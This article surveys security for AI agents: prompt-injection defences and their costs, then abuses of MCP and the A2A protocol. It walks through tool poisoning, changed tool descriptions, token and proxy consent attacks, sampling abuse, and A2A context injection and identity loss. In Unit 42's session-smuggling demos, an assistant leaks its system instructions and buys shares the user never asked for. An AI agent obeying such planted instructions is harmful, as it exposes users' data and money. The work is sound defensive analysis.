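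| Design | Test | Attack success, undefended → defended | Harmless tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PFI | AgentDojo plus data injection, four models | 58.0% → 0% | 72.7% → 55.7% completed | Kim and colleagues |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | little change | Shi and colleagues |
| Progent | AgentDojo with adapted attacks, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 7.7% | at most 7 points lower | Ma and colleagues |
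| Progent | AgentDojo | 3.8% defended | 60.8% completed | *SecureClaw* |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo | 0% defended | 29.9% completed | *SecureClaw* |
| CaMeL in each agent | Multi-agent AgentDojo, five models | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower on a separate test | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Multi-CaMeL | Multi-agent AgentDojo, five models | 12.9% → 0% | 24.8 points lower on a separate test | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

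CaMeL seems to lower scores less as models improve. On AssetOpsBench, the separate test in the table, the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, lost an average of 13.4 points with CaMeL in each agent, and less than one point more than that with multi-CaMeL. Better models presumably write better programs, but they still have to write long ones, and *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters.

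Requests that leave the agent more freedom also carry more risk. In Ma and colleagues' tests of undefended GPT-4o-mini, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action itself to outside content, such as a list of things to do, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. Progent kept the rate at or below 11% for all three kinds, even with adapted attacks. When the request was vague, it often did so by allowing only tools that read data, which would not be enough for the installation Ana requested.

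A shell is harder to control than a set of narrow tools, because a rule that allows a useful range of shell commands and excludes the harmful ones is harder to write than a rule that allows payments only to a known recipient. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style control to agents that work through a shell and tested them on five models. Neither measurably reduced attack success. Progent also cut task completion by 64% to 75% on three of the four models with utility figures. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations.

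### Training the model to resist

In that part of *INFUSE*, the only added defence that measurably improved security acted on the model itself. Developers can train a model to ignore instructions in retrieved data, or use prompts that mark untrusted text and repeat the user's request after it. These methods need no trust labels or fixed plans, and the agent keeps all its tools.

Some recent models already resist standard attacks well. GPT-5.5 followed none of the 949 injections in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, even without CaMeL. For that model and those attacks, adding CaMeL could only reduce the number of completed tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the result as immunity, because adaptive attackers in large-scale tests have succeeded against every frontier model examined. Training makes a model less likely to follow an injected instruction, but it doesn't limit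 what happens if the model does follow one.

Combining model training with Progent's rules can reduce the risk further. On AgentDojo, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. For Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to resist injection, the rate fell from 4.8% to 0.3%. Training reduced the number of malicious calls the agents attempted, and the rules blocked most of the rest.

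The two layers may still fail together. Progent's rules come from a language model that reads outside text when it proposes updates, so one convincing passage could mislead both models. The fake guide could also get past both layers.

### When the user stops reading

PFI raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asked before every tool call. At that rate, if one task in a thousand were attacked, a user would see about 1,500 alerts for each attacked task. Nearly all of them would be about legitimate work, so the user would soon learn that approving is usually correct.

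Research on older software suggests that users would stop paying attention to approval prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites studies in which few users read or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app, and in which people accepted dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. The paper adds that an agent's action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

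*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) provides similar evidence about agents. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of these, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information. For example, a short command to run a setup script looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. Ana would face the same problem with the commands in the fake guide. These were reports of problems, so they do not show how often users approve a harmful action.

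Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were tired or short of time. The paper concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust. This is a problem for PFI's option to always trust a source. A user may choose it just to stop the alerts, and the host then passes everything from that source to the trusted agent.

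Progent needs approval less often, because only 6% of its policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. Fewer requests should give Ana more time for each one, although Shi and colleagues did not test this with real users under time pressure.

Companies have also begun to automate the decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often offer a choice between frequent prompts and review by another language model, over which users may have little or no control. Automated review doesn't depend on a tired user, but the reviewing model can also make mistakes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Another approach is to predict what each user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access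 Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about sharing data with agents and used the answers to design a preliminary prediction model. Such a model might learn that Ana lets her assistant read her calendar, but it would not establish whether an unfamiliar repository is genuine, which is what Ana has to decide in the installation example.

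## How is the protocol between agents and tools abused?

The defences in the previous section mostly assume that the tools can be trusted. CaMeL's privileged model, for example, reads the tool descriptions before it writes its plan. When Ana adds a calendar to her assistant through MCP, whoever runs the calendar server writes those descriptions.

The MCP specification sets rules for servers and for clients, the part of a host that talks to a server. It marks binding rules with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD, but the protocol doesn't enforce either. According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the specification states that the protocol cannot enforce consent, privacy or tool safety. A rule therefore helps only if the party it binds is honest and has working software. For example, the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's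 page on listing and calling tools, requires servers to sanitise their output and limit the rate of calls, but a malicious operator can ignore both rules.

### The revision in force

Many of the rules changed in 2026. Under the revision of November 25, 2025, a client and a remote server could link their requests into a session. A release candidate locked on May 21 replaced this with a stateless core, in which each request carries everything the server needs to process it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The final version followed on July 28 and is still the newest specification on the Model Context Protocol blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The main aim was to let any of several machines answer any request, but the revision also tightened the authorization rules.

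Deployed software changes more slowly than the protocol. Anthropic was still rolling out support across its products on release day, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The Model Context Protocol changelog (2026) also requires new clients to accept results from older servers. Attacks on sessions therefore remain possible wherever the client and server both still use the old revision.

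In May, before the final release, the US National Security Agency published its own guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which outlines gaps to close before anyone relies on MCP in security-critical settings. TechInformed reports that the agency attributes much of the risk to implementation problems, including weak access controls, poor approval procedures and limited audit logs.

### A calendar request, step by step

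Suppose Ana asks whether she is free on Thursday afternoon. Under the November revision, her client would exchange opening messages with the calendar server and receive a session ID to attach to every later request. The client can skip this exchange under the July revision, because each request includes the protocol version and what the client supports.

In both cases, the assistant relies on the address in its settings belonging to the company Ana had in mind. The Model Context Protocol overview warns that the names clients and servers report for themselves are unverified, and advises against using them for security decisions. Some servers run on the user's own machine and can have the same privileges as the client, so if Ana used one, she would also be trusting its code with access to her laptop.

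The client then requests the list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description, a schema for its arguments and, optionally, annotations about its behaviour. The host adds the descriptions to the context. The assistant relies on them without checking that they match what the server's code does.

The model then chooses a tool and supplies Thursday's date. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that the client display the arguments before sending them so that private data doesn't leave unnoticed. A host can omit both steps and still conform. Once the client sends the call, the user has to trust the server with everything in the arguments.

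The server returns a result, which the host adds to the context. If the tool has an output schema, the client can check that each event has a title and a time, but a false appointment can still pass this check. The server also controls whether an error is reported. The specification recommends passing such errors to the model so that it can correct its call. A malicious server can use this to force the wasteful retries described earlier.

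### Poisoned descriptions

In tool poisoning, the attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. A calendar tool's description might claim that every call must include the user's recent emails. The model reads this as soon as the host puts the description in the context, even if it never calls the tool. The user may see nothing unusual, because a tool can have a separate title for display.

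Tool annotations can state, for example, that a tool only reads data. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The tools page has no equivalent requirement for ordinary tool descriptions, although it recommends showing users which tools the model can access. The Model Context Protocol's official *Security Best Practices* has no section on poisoned descriptions either.

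A stricter rule would be hard to apply, because the model needs the description to decide when and how to use the tool. If PFI replaced the description with an identifier, its trusted agent would have no explanation of what the tool was for. CaMeL keeps tool results away from its planning model, but a poisoned description reaches that model directly. Progent could still block the harmful call if its rules did not allow it.

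Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a malicious MCP server, described earlier, provides the best measurements of this kind of attack. In most runs, the models followed the elaborate procedure in the tool's descriptions and messages. This result can't be used as a rate for data theft, because a model might accept pointless filler but refuse to send private emails.

Bastion's *MCP Security Best Practices*, a vendor's guide, cites a 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs of an attack that stole WhatsApp data. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

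### Descriptions that change after approval

An operator can also publish an honest description, wait for users to approve the tool, and then change the text. The specification allows a server's tool list to change. A server that supports change notifications should send one to subscribed clients. Since July, each list also has an expiry time, after which the client can fetch a new copy.

These features keep the list current, but they do not require the host to ask Ana for approval again when a description changes, and the tools page does not mention renewed approval. The notification comes from the same operator who changed the description.

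A host could store a fingerprint of the tool definition Ana approved and, if the definition changes, block the tool until she has reviewed the change. This would stop new instructions in the description, but it wouldn't detect new code behind an unchanged description because the client can't inspect a remote server's software.

The July revision also prevents an honest server from showing different tool lists on different connections, but the list can still depend on the user's authorization. A security reviewer who logs in with his own account may therefore not see the tools that the server offers Ana.

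### Servers that pose as others

A malicious server can use an honest company's name because the protocol does not verify names. The specification only advises clients not to rely on them. An encrypted web connection can confirm that the client has reached a particular domain, but Ana still has to know whether that domain belongs to the company she wants. She had the same problem with the installation guide.

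Tool names can also collide, because they only need to be unique within one server. Two servers might each offer a tool called "search", and a host that confuses the two could send a query about Ana's private files to the wrong company. The Model Context Protocol tools page recommends adding a server identifier to each tool's name. The identifier should come from the host, because two servers can report the same name for themselves.

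A malicious program can also pose as a client. The July revision favours client metadata documents, which are web pages that describe a client and prove that someone controls the page's domain. They can't prove which program is waiting for the reply on the user's machine. Malware on Ana's laptop could therefore point to her assistant's document, wait for her to approve the familiar name, and collect the authorization code. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires the approval page to show where the code will go and recommends an extra warning when the only destination is the user's machine. Ana would still have to understand what the warning means, because her real assistant may also receive its codes on the laptop and trigger the same warning.

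### One server's influence on another

The host usually puts tool descriptions and results from all connected servers into one context. Text from the calendar server can therefore influence how the model uses Ana's email server. For example, it might cause the model to add a hidden recipient to her next message. The email server would normally accept the request, because it would be well formed and come from her own client with a valid credential.

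In a blog post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the risk as a property of the whole session, because users routinely combine tools from several servers. The post adds that an agent with an unrestricted shell is in danger with or without MCP. The protocol makes it easy to assemble a dangerous combination of tools.

The post quotes a proposed rule that a host never let one task do all three of the following: read private data, see untrusted content and send data out. This would stop the hidden recipient if the host tracked the calendar's text as untrusted. But the host would need to know which tools do each of these things, and if it relied on annotations, the malicious server could describe its own tools as harmless. The specification recommends a way to distinguish tools with the same name, but its tools page has no rule that keeps one server's text away from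 another server's tools.

Lee and colleagues' looping tools offer indirect evidence, since they caused agents to do extra work even though the tools were unrelated to the user's tasks. But the experiment measured cost and did not test whether the malicious tools could redirect a sensitive call to another server.

### Tokens sent to the wrong service

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on a user's behalf without knowing their password. An authorization server asks the user for consent and issues an access token (unrelated to the text tokens a model processes), which the program presents with each request. Each access token should have an audience, meaning the service that may accept it.

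Suppose Ana's client holds a token for the calendar server, and that server's operator tries it on her employer's file server. If the file server doesn't check the token's audience, it may accept the token and open her files. A related error is token passthrough, in which an MCP server forwards a client's token to another service. That service may treat the token as already checked. Its logs may also show the wrong source for the request, which makes later investigation harder.

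The specification requires a server to reject tokens issued for anyone else and to obtain a separate token when it calls another service. Clients must name the intended server when they request a token. These rules work only if the authorization server can restrict a token to that server and the receiving service checks the restriction. A dishonest calendar operator can ignore the rules, but a file server that follows them will refuse his stolen token.

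Stolen tokens do more damage when they carry broad rights. The official guidance recommends starting with a small set and requesting more when an operation needs them. But if a server doesn't specify the rights it needs, the client by default requests every right the server lists. The guidance justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client can't judge which rights matter and that the user can decide during consent. It also warns that users abandon consent dialogs with too many entries.

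A mix-up attack tricks the client into sending a credential to the wrong authorization server. The attacker runs one of the authorization servers that Ana's client uses and gets the client to send him a code issued by an honest server. MCP clients are particularly exposed because one client deals with many servers. If the reply includes the issuer's name, the July revision requires the client to compare it with the name it recorded at the start. Authorization servers should include the name but don't have to, so the attack remains possible when an honest server omits it.

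### Consent that a proxy reuses

An authorization proxy is an MCP server that gives many clients access to another company's service. Suppose Ana uses one to connect her assistant to a document service. The document service identifies the proxy by a single ID, whichever client is behind it. The official guidance describes how an attacker can turn this proxy into a confused deputy:

1. Ana approves the proxy on the document service's consent page. The service stores a cookie in her browser to remember her decision.
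2. The attacker registers his own program with the proxy as a new client and gives an address he controls for the reply.
3. He sends Ana a link that starts an authorization request for his program, and she clicks it.
4. The document service sees the proxy's familiar ID and Ana's cookie, so it skips the consent page.
5. The service sends a code to the proxy, which then sends its own code to the attacker's address.
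6. The attacker exchanges that code for an access token and opens Ana's documents through the proxy.

The failure occurs at step 4, where the service can't tell two clients apart and applies the consent Ana gave for one to the other. No language model is involved, so neither PFI nor a model trained to resist injection would help.

The specification requires the proxy to get consent for each newly registered client before contacting the document service. Under the guidance, the proxy's own page must show the client's name, the rights it requests and the address that will receive the reply. The proxy must store the value that lets the process continue only after Ana approves, because otherwise the attacker could bypass the page.

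The July revision deprecates the automatic registration used in step 2 but still allows it. The proxy needs its consent page even with metadata documents, because an attacker can publish such a document for his own program on a domain he owns.

The guidance gives the conditions and steps for these authorization attacks but reports no trials. A success rate would be less informative here than for prompt injection, because the software behaves the same way whenever the conditions hold. It would be more useful to know what share of deployed servers meet those conditions. Bastion, a vendor, calls token passthrough one of the most common bad practices in production, but its claim is weaker evidence than a count.

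### From stolen sessions to stolen handles

Under the November revision, an attacker who obtained a session ID could act as its owner if the server accepted the ID as proof of identity. The July revision prevents this attack by removing protocol sessions and their IDs.

Many servers still need to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket. They now return a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. If the server doesn't check who is presenting the handle, anyone who guesses or steals it can use the owner's basket.

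Handles also create a new way to leak the identifier. A session ID stayed in the transport data, where the model couldn't see it, but a handle is in the model's context. Injected text could therefore get the model to pass the handle to another server. The guidance forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as proof of identity. It recommends random handles tied to the authenticated user, which would make a leaked handle useless to anyone else. A server without user accounts can't tie handles to users, so anyone who has the handle has access. In that case, the handle should be hard to guess and should expire.

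### Replayed requests

A replay attack sends a valid request again to repeat its effect, such as a payment. MCP's request IDs exist to match answers to requests, and they don't prevent replay. A sender must not reuse an ID while it is waiting for an answer, but may reuse it afterwards.

Under the July revision, a client also repeats a call when the tool needs a confirmation partway through. The server returns a question and may attach saved state. The client collects the answer, then sends the original call again with it and any saved state. A dishonest client could alter that state, perhaps to change the price of a booking that Ana has already confirmed, or submit the same state twice.

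The rules against altering returned state are stricter than those against replaying it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's summary, servers must treat returned state as attacker-controlled and protect its integrity whenever it affects authorization, access to resources or business logic. For replay, the draft edition of the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* recommends that the state include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a reference to the original request. These checks stop another user from submitting the state, but the same user could still submit it twice before it expires. Where a second use would cause harm, the server must keep its own record of what it has already accepted.

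The official software kits for building servers also differ in how they protect state. The Python kit has a component that seals outgoing state and checks it on return, according to the Model Context Protocol's *request_state* documentation. According to its beta documentation, the TypeScript kit applies no protection unless the developer adds an optional helper, whose default expiry is ten minutes. Two developers could therefore follow the same specification and end up with different protection if one overlooked that helper.

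Honest clients can also repeat requests. If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to send a new request, even though the first may already have taken effect. According to TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask*, the NSA's guidance notes that MCP does not itself ensure that repeating a request is harmless. An attacker who can interrupt the connection after the flight is booked but before the confirmation arrives might get Ana's client to book it again.

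In the new revision, each web request also repeats the method and tool name from its body in its headers, so that a gateway can allow or block the call without reading the body. If the headers name a harmless search tool but the body names one that deletes files, the gateway could approve the wrong operation. Under the release candidate, servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. Akamai, a security vendor, lists manipulation of client-controlled metadata among the risks that the revision introduces.

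### A server that borrows the client's model

Sampling lets a server request that the client run its language model on a prompt the server supplies. A calendar server without its own model might use it to summarise a long meeting note. Ana pays for the tokens and the server receives the answer. A malicious operator could request long answers to increase her bill, or use her account to generate text for his other work without paying. Sampling can also expose private data. For example, a now-deprecated option let a server request that the client include context from all connected servers.

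The specification allows sampling, and the official security guidance has no section on its abuse. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) described sampling as a way for servers to start agentic behaviour and further model calls. The July revision ends unprompted requests by letting a server request sampling only while it is processing a call from the client, and only if the client has declared support for it. A malicious server can still respond to an ordinary calendar query with a sampling request, and respond to the retry with another. The page on multi-round requests explicitly allows repeated requests and sets no maximum.

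At the earlier illustrative price of $10 per million output tokens, ten requests for 16,000 tokens each would cost Ana $1.60, plus the cost of the input. A cap on turns in the agent loop would not limit this spending if the host counted the whole exchange as one tool call. The budget guarantee in *Bounded Autonomy* would also fail if sampling requests bypassed the gateway.

A client can avoid the problem by not declaring support for sampling. The July revision deprecates the feature and advises servers to call a model provider directly, in which case the server's operator would pay for the tokens. But sampling will keep working for at least twelve months, and the Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* says the Python kit still includes it, with a warning to developers. Until sampling is removed, a host that supports it needs to count those tokens against the same budget as the rest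 of the task.

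## How is the protocol between agents abused?

When Ana's assistant uses A2A to request a new backup licence from the software company's agent, it states only the result it needs, and the company's agent decides how to provide it.

Google published A2A in April 2025. According to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 became final on March 12, 2026, and the project joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation on August 17.

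### A task from start to finish

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, divide an A2A exchange into six stages. For Ana's licence, they would go as follows.

1. **Discovery.** The assistant fetches the company's agent card, usually from a fixed address on its website. The card is a document in which the agent's operator states who the agent is, what skills it has, where to reach it and how to log in. The operator can sign the card, but doesn't have to.
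2. **Authentication.** The assistant logs in by a method that the card names, such as OAuth. The credential travels with the web request and not in the message itself, and it identifies only the immediate caller.
3. **Initiation.** The assistant asks for a licence. The company's agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier. A second identifier, the context ID, groups related tasks so that the agent can use the earlier conversation.
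4. **Execution.** The agent works on the task. The assistant can ask for updates, keep a connection open to receive them, or register a webhook, which is a web address to which the agent sends them.
5. **Interruption.** The agent can pause the task to request more information or authorization. If its client is itself working for somebody else, that client can pause its own task and pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person.
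6. **Termination.** The task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The agent delivers any result, such as a licence file, as an artifact.

The assistant sees only the card, the messages, the task's status and the artifacts, not the other agent's tools, memory or plan. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this "opaque execution" among its guiding principles because it lets companies work together without revealing how their agents operate. But Ana's assistant can't tell whether the company's agent issued the licence itself, passed her billing details to three other agents or kept a copy. Even the status "completed" is the remote agent's own claim. A defence such as PFI can label what comes back as untrusted, but it can't track Ana's data inside another company's agent.

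### Searching the specification for missing rules

Lotfi and colleagues looked for attacks that would work even if all participants met every requirement and recommendation in the specification and turned on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. Their attacker has a valid account and sends only messages that the protocol permits, so any attack that remains must exploit a missing rule.

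Their tool, A2ABreak, uses language models to turn the specification into a state machine, which maps the conditions an exchange can be in (states) and the events that move it from one to another (transitions). The tool extracted 929 statements and checked them against the original text. Most described only data fields. From the other 283, the tool built a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions after merging duplicates.

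A2ABreak then searched the map for sensitive steps without a check. For each candidate attack, it tested whether the path existed, whether any rule prevented it, and whether the missing protection was defined elsewhere in the specification. Five runs produced 17 candidates, and the automatic test rejected one. Three authors reviewed the other 16. They confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, found one duplicate and rejected four that existing rules prevented.

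Without the duplicate, 11 of 15 candidates were correct, which gives a precision of 73.3%. Lotfi and colleagues also report an F1 score of 84.6%. This score combines precision (*P*) with recall (*R*), the share of all real flaws that the tool finds:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With a precision of 11/15, an F1 of 84.6% requires perfect recall. But the paper has no independent list of A2A's flaws against which to measure recall. The recall figure apparently means that the automatic test rejected no real flaw among the tool's own 17 candidates, and it excludes any flaw that none of the five runs proposed.

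On 14 other protocols whose state machines experts had already validated, the tool recovered 210 of 297 transitions. If its map of A2A has similar gaps, it could well have missed attacks that use the missing transitions.

The paper compares its results with those of Claude Opus 4.6 working from the specification alone. Two runs produced nine candidates, none of which passed the same verification. This suggests the state machine helped, although the comparison covers only two runs of one model.

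These are the 11 confirmed findings:

| Stage | Finding | Threat category |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unverified skill claims | Spoofing |
| Discovery | Weak basis for trusting a card's signing key | Spoofing |
| Initiation | Entry into another client's context | Disclosure, tampering |
| Execution | Updates that continue after access ends | Disclosure |
| Execution | Results sent in pieces without an integrity check | Tampering |
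| Execution | Conflicts between simultaneous requests | Tampering, elevation of privilege |
| Execution | Unverified webhook addresses | Denial of service, disclosure |
| Interruption | Growing authorization scope | Elevation of privilege |
| Interruption | Loss of the original user's identity | Spoofing, disclosure |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Denial of service |
| Interruption | No timeout after an interruption | Denial of service |

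Lotfi and colleagues work through three of these in detail: entry into another client's context, loss of the user's identity, and unverified skill claims.

### Entering another client's context

Suppose Ana's assistant has been discussing her renewal with the company's agent. The context contains her billing address and a discount that a sales manager approved. Ben, another customer, has his own account with the same agent and has learned Ana's context ID.

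1. Ben's agent logs in with its own valid credentials.
2. It sends a message that contains Ana's context ID but no task ID. The specification allows clients to start a new task in an existing context this way.
3. The server checks only that the task and context IDs are consistent. Since there is no task ID, nothing conflicts, and the server opens Ben's task in Ana's context.
4. The company's agent answers Ben using Ana's history, and may reveal her discount.
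5. Ben's message stays in the history. If it gives a false billing address, the agent may use that address the next time Ana's assistant gets in touch.

The specification requires servers to check that a client is allowed to access a task, but it has no such rule for contexts. Lotfi and colleagues propose that the server record which authenticated client created each context and reject messages from anyone else. That client could still authorize others, since coworkers may need to share a conversation.

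The attack requires a valid context ID, and the paper doesn't explain how Ben would get one. He has practically no chance of guessing a long random ID, but servers may accept IDs that clients make up, and some clients might choose predictable ones. The IDs can also leak, because they appear in the updates that agents send to webhooks. Ghumare advises developers to label their monitoring records with task and context IDs, which helps them trace faults but also exposes the IDs to anyone who can read the records.

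Server operators can fix this flaw without waiting for a new version of A2A, because the check happens entirely on the server. Some may already have done so. Lotfi and colleagues analysed the specification and did not count how many deployed servers lack the check.

### Losing the original user

Each agent in an A2A chain authenticates only to the next one. Suppose Ana's assistant gives the renewal to a licence broker's agent, which an attacker controls.

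1. The assistant logs in to the broker's agent with its own credentials. Nothing in the protocol tells the broker's agent that the task comes from Ana.
2. The broker's agent delegates the payment to an honest payment agent, which sees only the broker.
3. The payment agent needs access to Ana's account, so it pauses its task and requests authorization.
4. The broker's agent pauses its own task and passes the request to Ana's assistant. The request doesn't have to identify the agent that made it or the agents that forwarded it.
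5. Ana sees a request that appears to come from her own assistant, and she obtains a credential from her bank. The bank receives no information about the chain through A2A either.
6. If the credential travels back through the broker's agent, the attacker can keep it and use it again.

Ghumare explains that an agent requesting a credential should receive it through a separate channel which that agent controls, because every agent in the chain can read a credential passed along the chain. This would prevent the theft in step 6, but only if Ana or her assistant knew which agent to send the credential to. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the protocol never identifies that agent.

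They propose a signed token that names the original user and every agent in the chain. An authorization request would have to carry this token, so Ana and her bank could see that the payment agent needed access and that the request had come through the broker. The resulting credential would work only with a named service and only for an agent holding a particular cryptographic key, so the broker's agent could copy the credential but not use it.

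Ana would still have to decide whether a broker belonged in the chain, but she could at least ask, which she can't do when the request seems to come from her own assistant.

### False skills on a genuine card

A client chooses a remote agent largely by its card. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a host agent that compares the available agents and sends the task to whichever seems most qualified. But the skills on a card are only names, descriptions, tags and examples that the agent's own operator wrote.

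An attacker could therefore publish a card for an agent that supposedly specialises in tax returns. Ana's assistant finds the card, logs in and sends her income records. The attacker's agent copies the records and returns an invented tax calculation. Every message is valid, and the task ends as "completed". If another agent then uses the calculation, the error spreads.

Signing doesn't prevent this, because a valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular key signed the card and that nobody has changed it since. Even the key may prove little, because a card can point to the address of its own signing key, so an attacker can supply both the card and a key that verifies it. This appears to be the concern behind the separate finding about key trust.

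Lotfi and colleagues propose that independent parties attest to an agent's skills. For example, a professional body might sign a statement, with an expiry date, that an agent is qualified to prepare tax returns. Before delegating a sensitive task, the client would have to check this statement using a key from its own settings, not one supplied by the card.

It is debatable whether false claims are a flaw in the protocol. An encrypted connection to an online shop doesn't prove the shop will deliver the goods, and few people would call that a fault in web encryption. Attestation would also leave much of the danger in place, since a competent tax agent can steal records as easily as an incompetent one. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that their fix doesn't attest to how an agent behaves while it runs.

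An attacker can also put a prompt injection in the card itself, because the card's text enters the client's context. Poisoned MCP tool descriptions work the same way. Ghumare recommends treating every card as untrusted input.

### What the machine-checked models prove

Lotfi and colleagues also built formal models of these three findings in Alloy and TLA+, languages for describing systems so that a program can search their possible behaviours. In each model, the program found a sequence of permitted steps that broke the intended security rule under A2A's existing protections, but the rule held with the proposed repair.

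This is good evidence that the specification allows the attacks, provided that the models represent it correctly. It doesn't show that anyone has attacked a deployed system this way, or that most systems would be vulnerable. The reviewers confirmed the other eight findings, but no formal model covers them.

Research on running A2A systems is also at an early stage. *A2ASECBENCH* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that it describes as the first comprehensive security evaluation of multi-agent systems built on such protocols. Lotfi and colleagues can therefore claim to be first only in systematically analysing the specification. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares A2A with three other protocols and identifies twelve risks, but its only measured experiment concerns MCP.

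### Availability flaws

Three of the findings can lead to denial of service. Lotfi and colleagues list them without working through an attack, so the examples here are illustrations.

In circular delegation, the company's agent might delegate a licence check to a reseller's agent, which delegates it back. Each then waits for the other to finish. If one of them requests authorization, the request can pass back and forth without reaching a person. Opaque execution makes the loop hard to notice, because each agent sees only the agents it deals with directly. The signed chain proposed to address identity loss could also help, since an agent that found its own name in the chain could refuse the task.

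The specification also sets no time limit on interrupted tasks. An attacker could open thousands of tasks that need a further reply and never send one, leaving the server to store them all. Deleting interrupted tasks after an hour could also remove legitimate ones, such as a task waiting for a manager who is on holiday. Limiting the number of interrupted tasks per client would do less harm to honest users, although an attacker could get around the limit with more accounts.

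An attacker can use webhooks to flood a victim with traffic by registering the victim's web address and starting tasks that generate many updates, which the agent then sends to that address. The victim's server will probably reject these unexpected messages, and the agent may try again. The specification recommends waiting longer between attempts, which reduces the load.

According to Ghumare, the protocol also recommends that agents refuse webhook addresses on private networks. An agent that follows this advice can't be tricked into sending requests to a company's internal machines. *A2ABREAK* assumes full compliance, including with such recommendations, so its finding should apply mainly to public addresses. A server could remove much of the remaining risk by sending a random code to a new address and waiting for the owner to return it.

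### Privilege flaws

Authorization can also broaden as a request moves between agents. Suppose the payment agent needs permission to make one payment of $40, but the broker's agent asks Ana for permission to make payments in general. A2A has no standard way to tie the permission to the original task, so neither Ana nor her bank can check one against the other. Ana might approve because she did ask for a licence.

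The finding about simultaneous requests depends on a gap between when an agent checks a condition and when it acts on it. For example, an agent might confirm that Ana has approved a refund to her own account, but a second message to the same task changes the account number before the agent sends the money. If the agent doesn't check again, it uses her approval for a payment she never saw. The three sub-agents that overspent a shared budget in Khan's test made the same kind of mistake. The usual remedy is to lock the task between the check and the action, or to repeat the check immediately before acting.

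### An omission or a design choice?

Lotfi and colleagues told A2A's maintainers about context injection and identity loss, the findings they consider most severe, and sent them the proposed repairs. They say that the project's Technical Steering Committee has responded and that they are working with it on the specification, but they don't describe the response.

The maintainers may reasonably see some of these gaps as deliberate. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) quotes the current release, which leaves authorization boundaries to each agent's own authorization model. Under that approach, if a server lets Ben into Ana's context, the fault is in the server's authorization model, not the protocol. A2ABreak's rules still count a missing mechanism as a vulnerability when the specification vaguely leaves the matter to implementers.

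The difference matters little in practice for context injection, because any server can add the check. It matters more for identity loss, because if the broker's agent drops Ana's identity, the payment agent can't restore it, however good its own authorization is. A fix works only if every agent in the chain supports it, which is a strong reason to put it in the protocol or a standard extension.

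A new section in the working draft, which AGNTCY also quotes, forbids one way in which an agent's permissions could grow. An agent must not treat the request for authorization as permission to do anything, or assume that a credential obtained during one interruption covers later messages in the same task. But according to the draft, A2A itself doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. Neither AGNTCY nor Lotfi and colleagues link this text to the A2ABreak report.

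### Smuggling instructions into a session

A remote agent can also abuse a conversation without exploiting a gap in the protocol's rules. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls one such technique agent session smuggling. *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Underhill, November 2025) reported the work. The client sends a normal request, and the malicious agent inserts extra questions or instructions while working on it, then returns the expected answer.

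Unit 42 built two demonstrations with a financial assistant as the client and a malicious research assistant as the remote agent. In both, the user asked for market news. In one, the research assistant asked a series of apparently harmless questions before delivering the news, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. The exchange took up 17 entries in the activity log, but an ordinary chat window would probably have shown only the news.

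In the other demonstration, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares the user had not requested. Unit 42 assumed the attacker already knew about the tool for buying shares, perhaps from the first attack. The report gives no success rates, and Unit 42 had not seen the technique used outside its own tests.

Unit 42 states that this is not a vulnerability in A2A, and that any protocol with memory and several turns could have the same problem. It argues that MCP servers are less suited to such attacks because they usually keep no history and don't run a model. However, a malicious operator can build an MCP server that does both. Zhou and colleagues' server, for example, adapted its replies over several calls.

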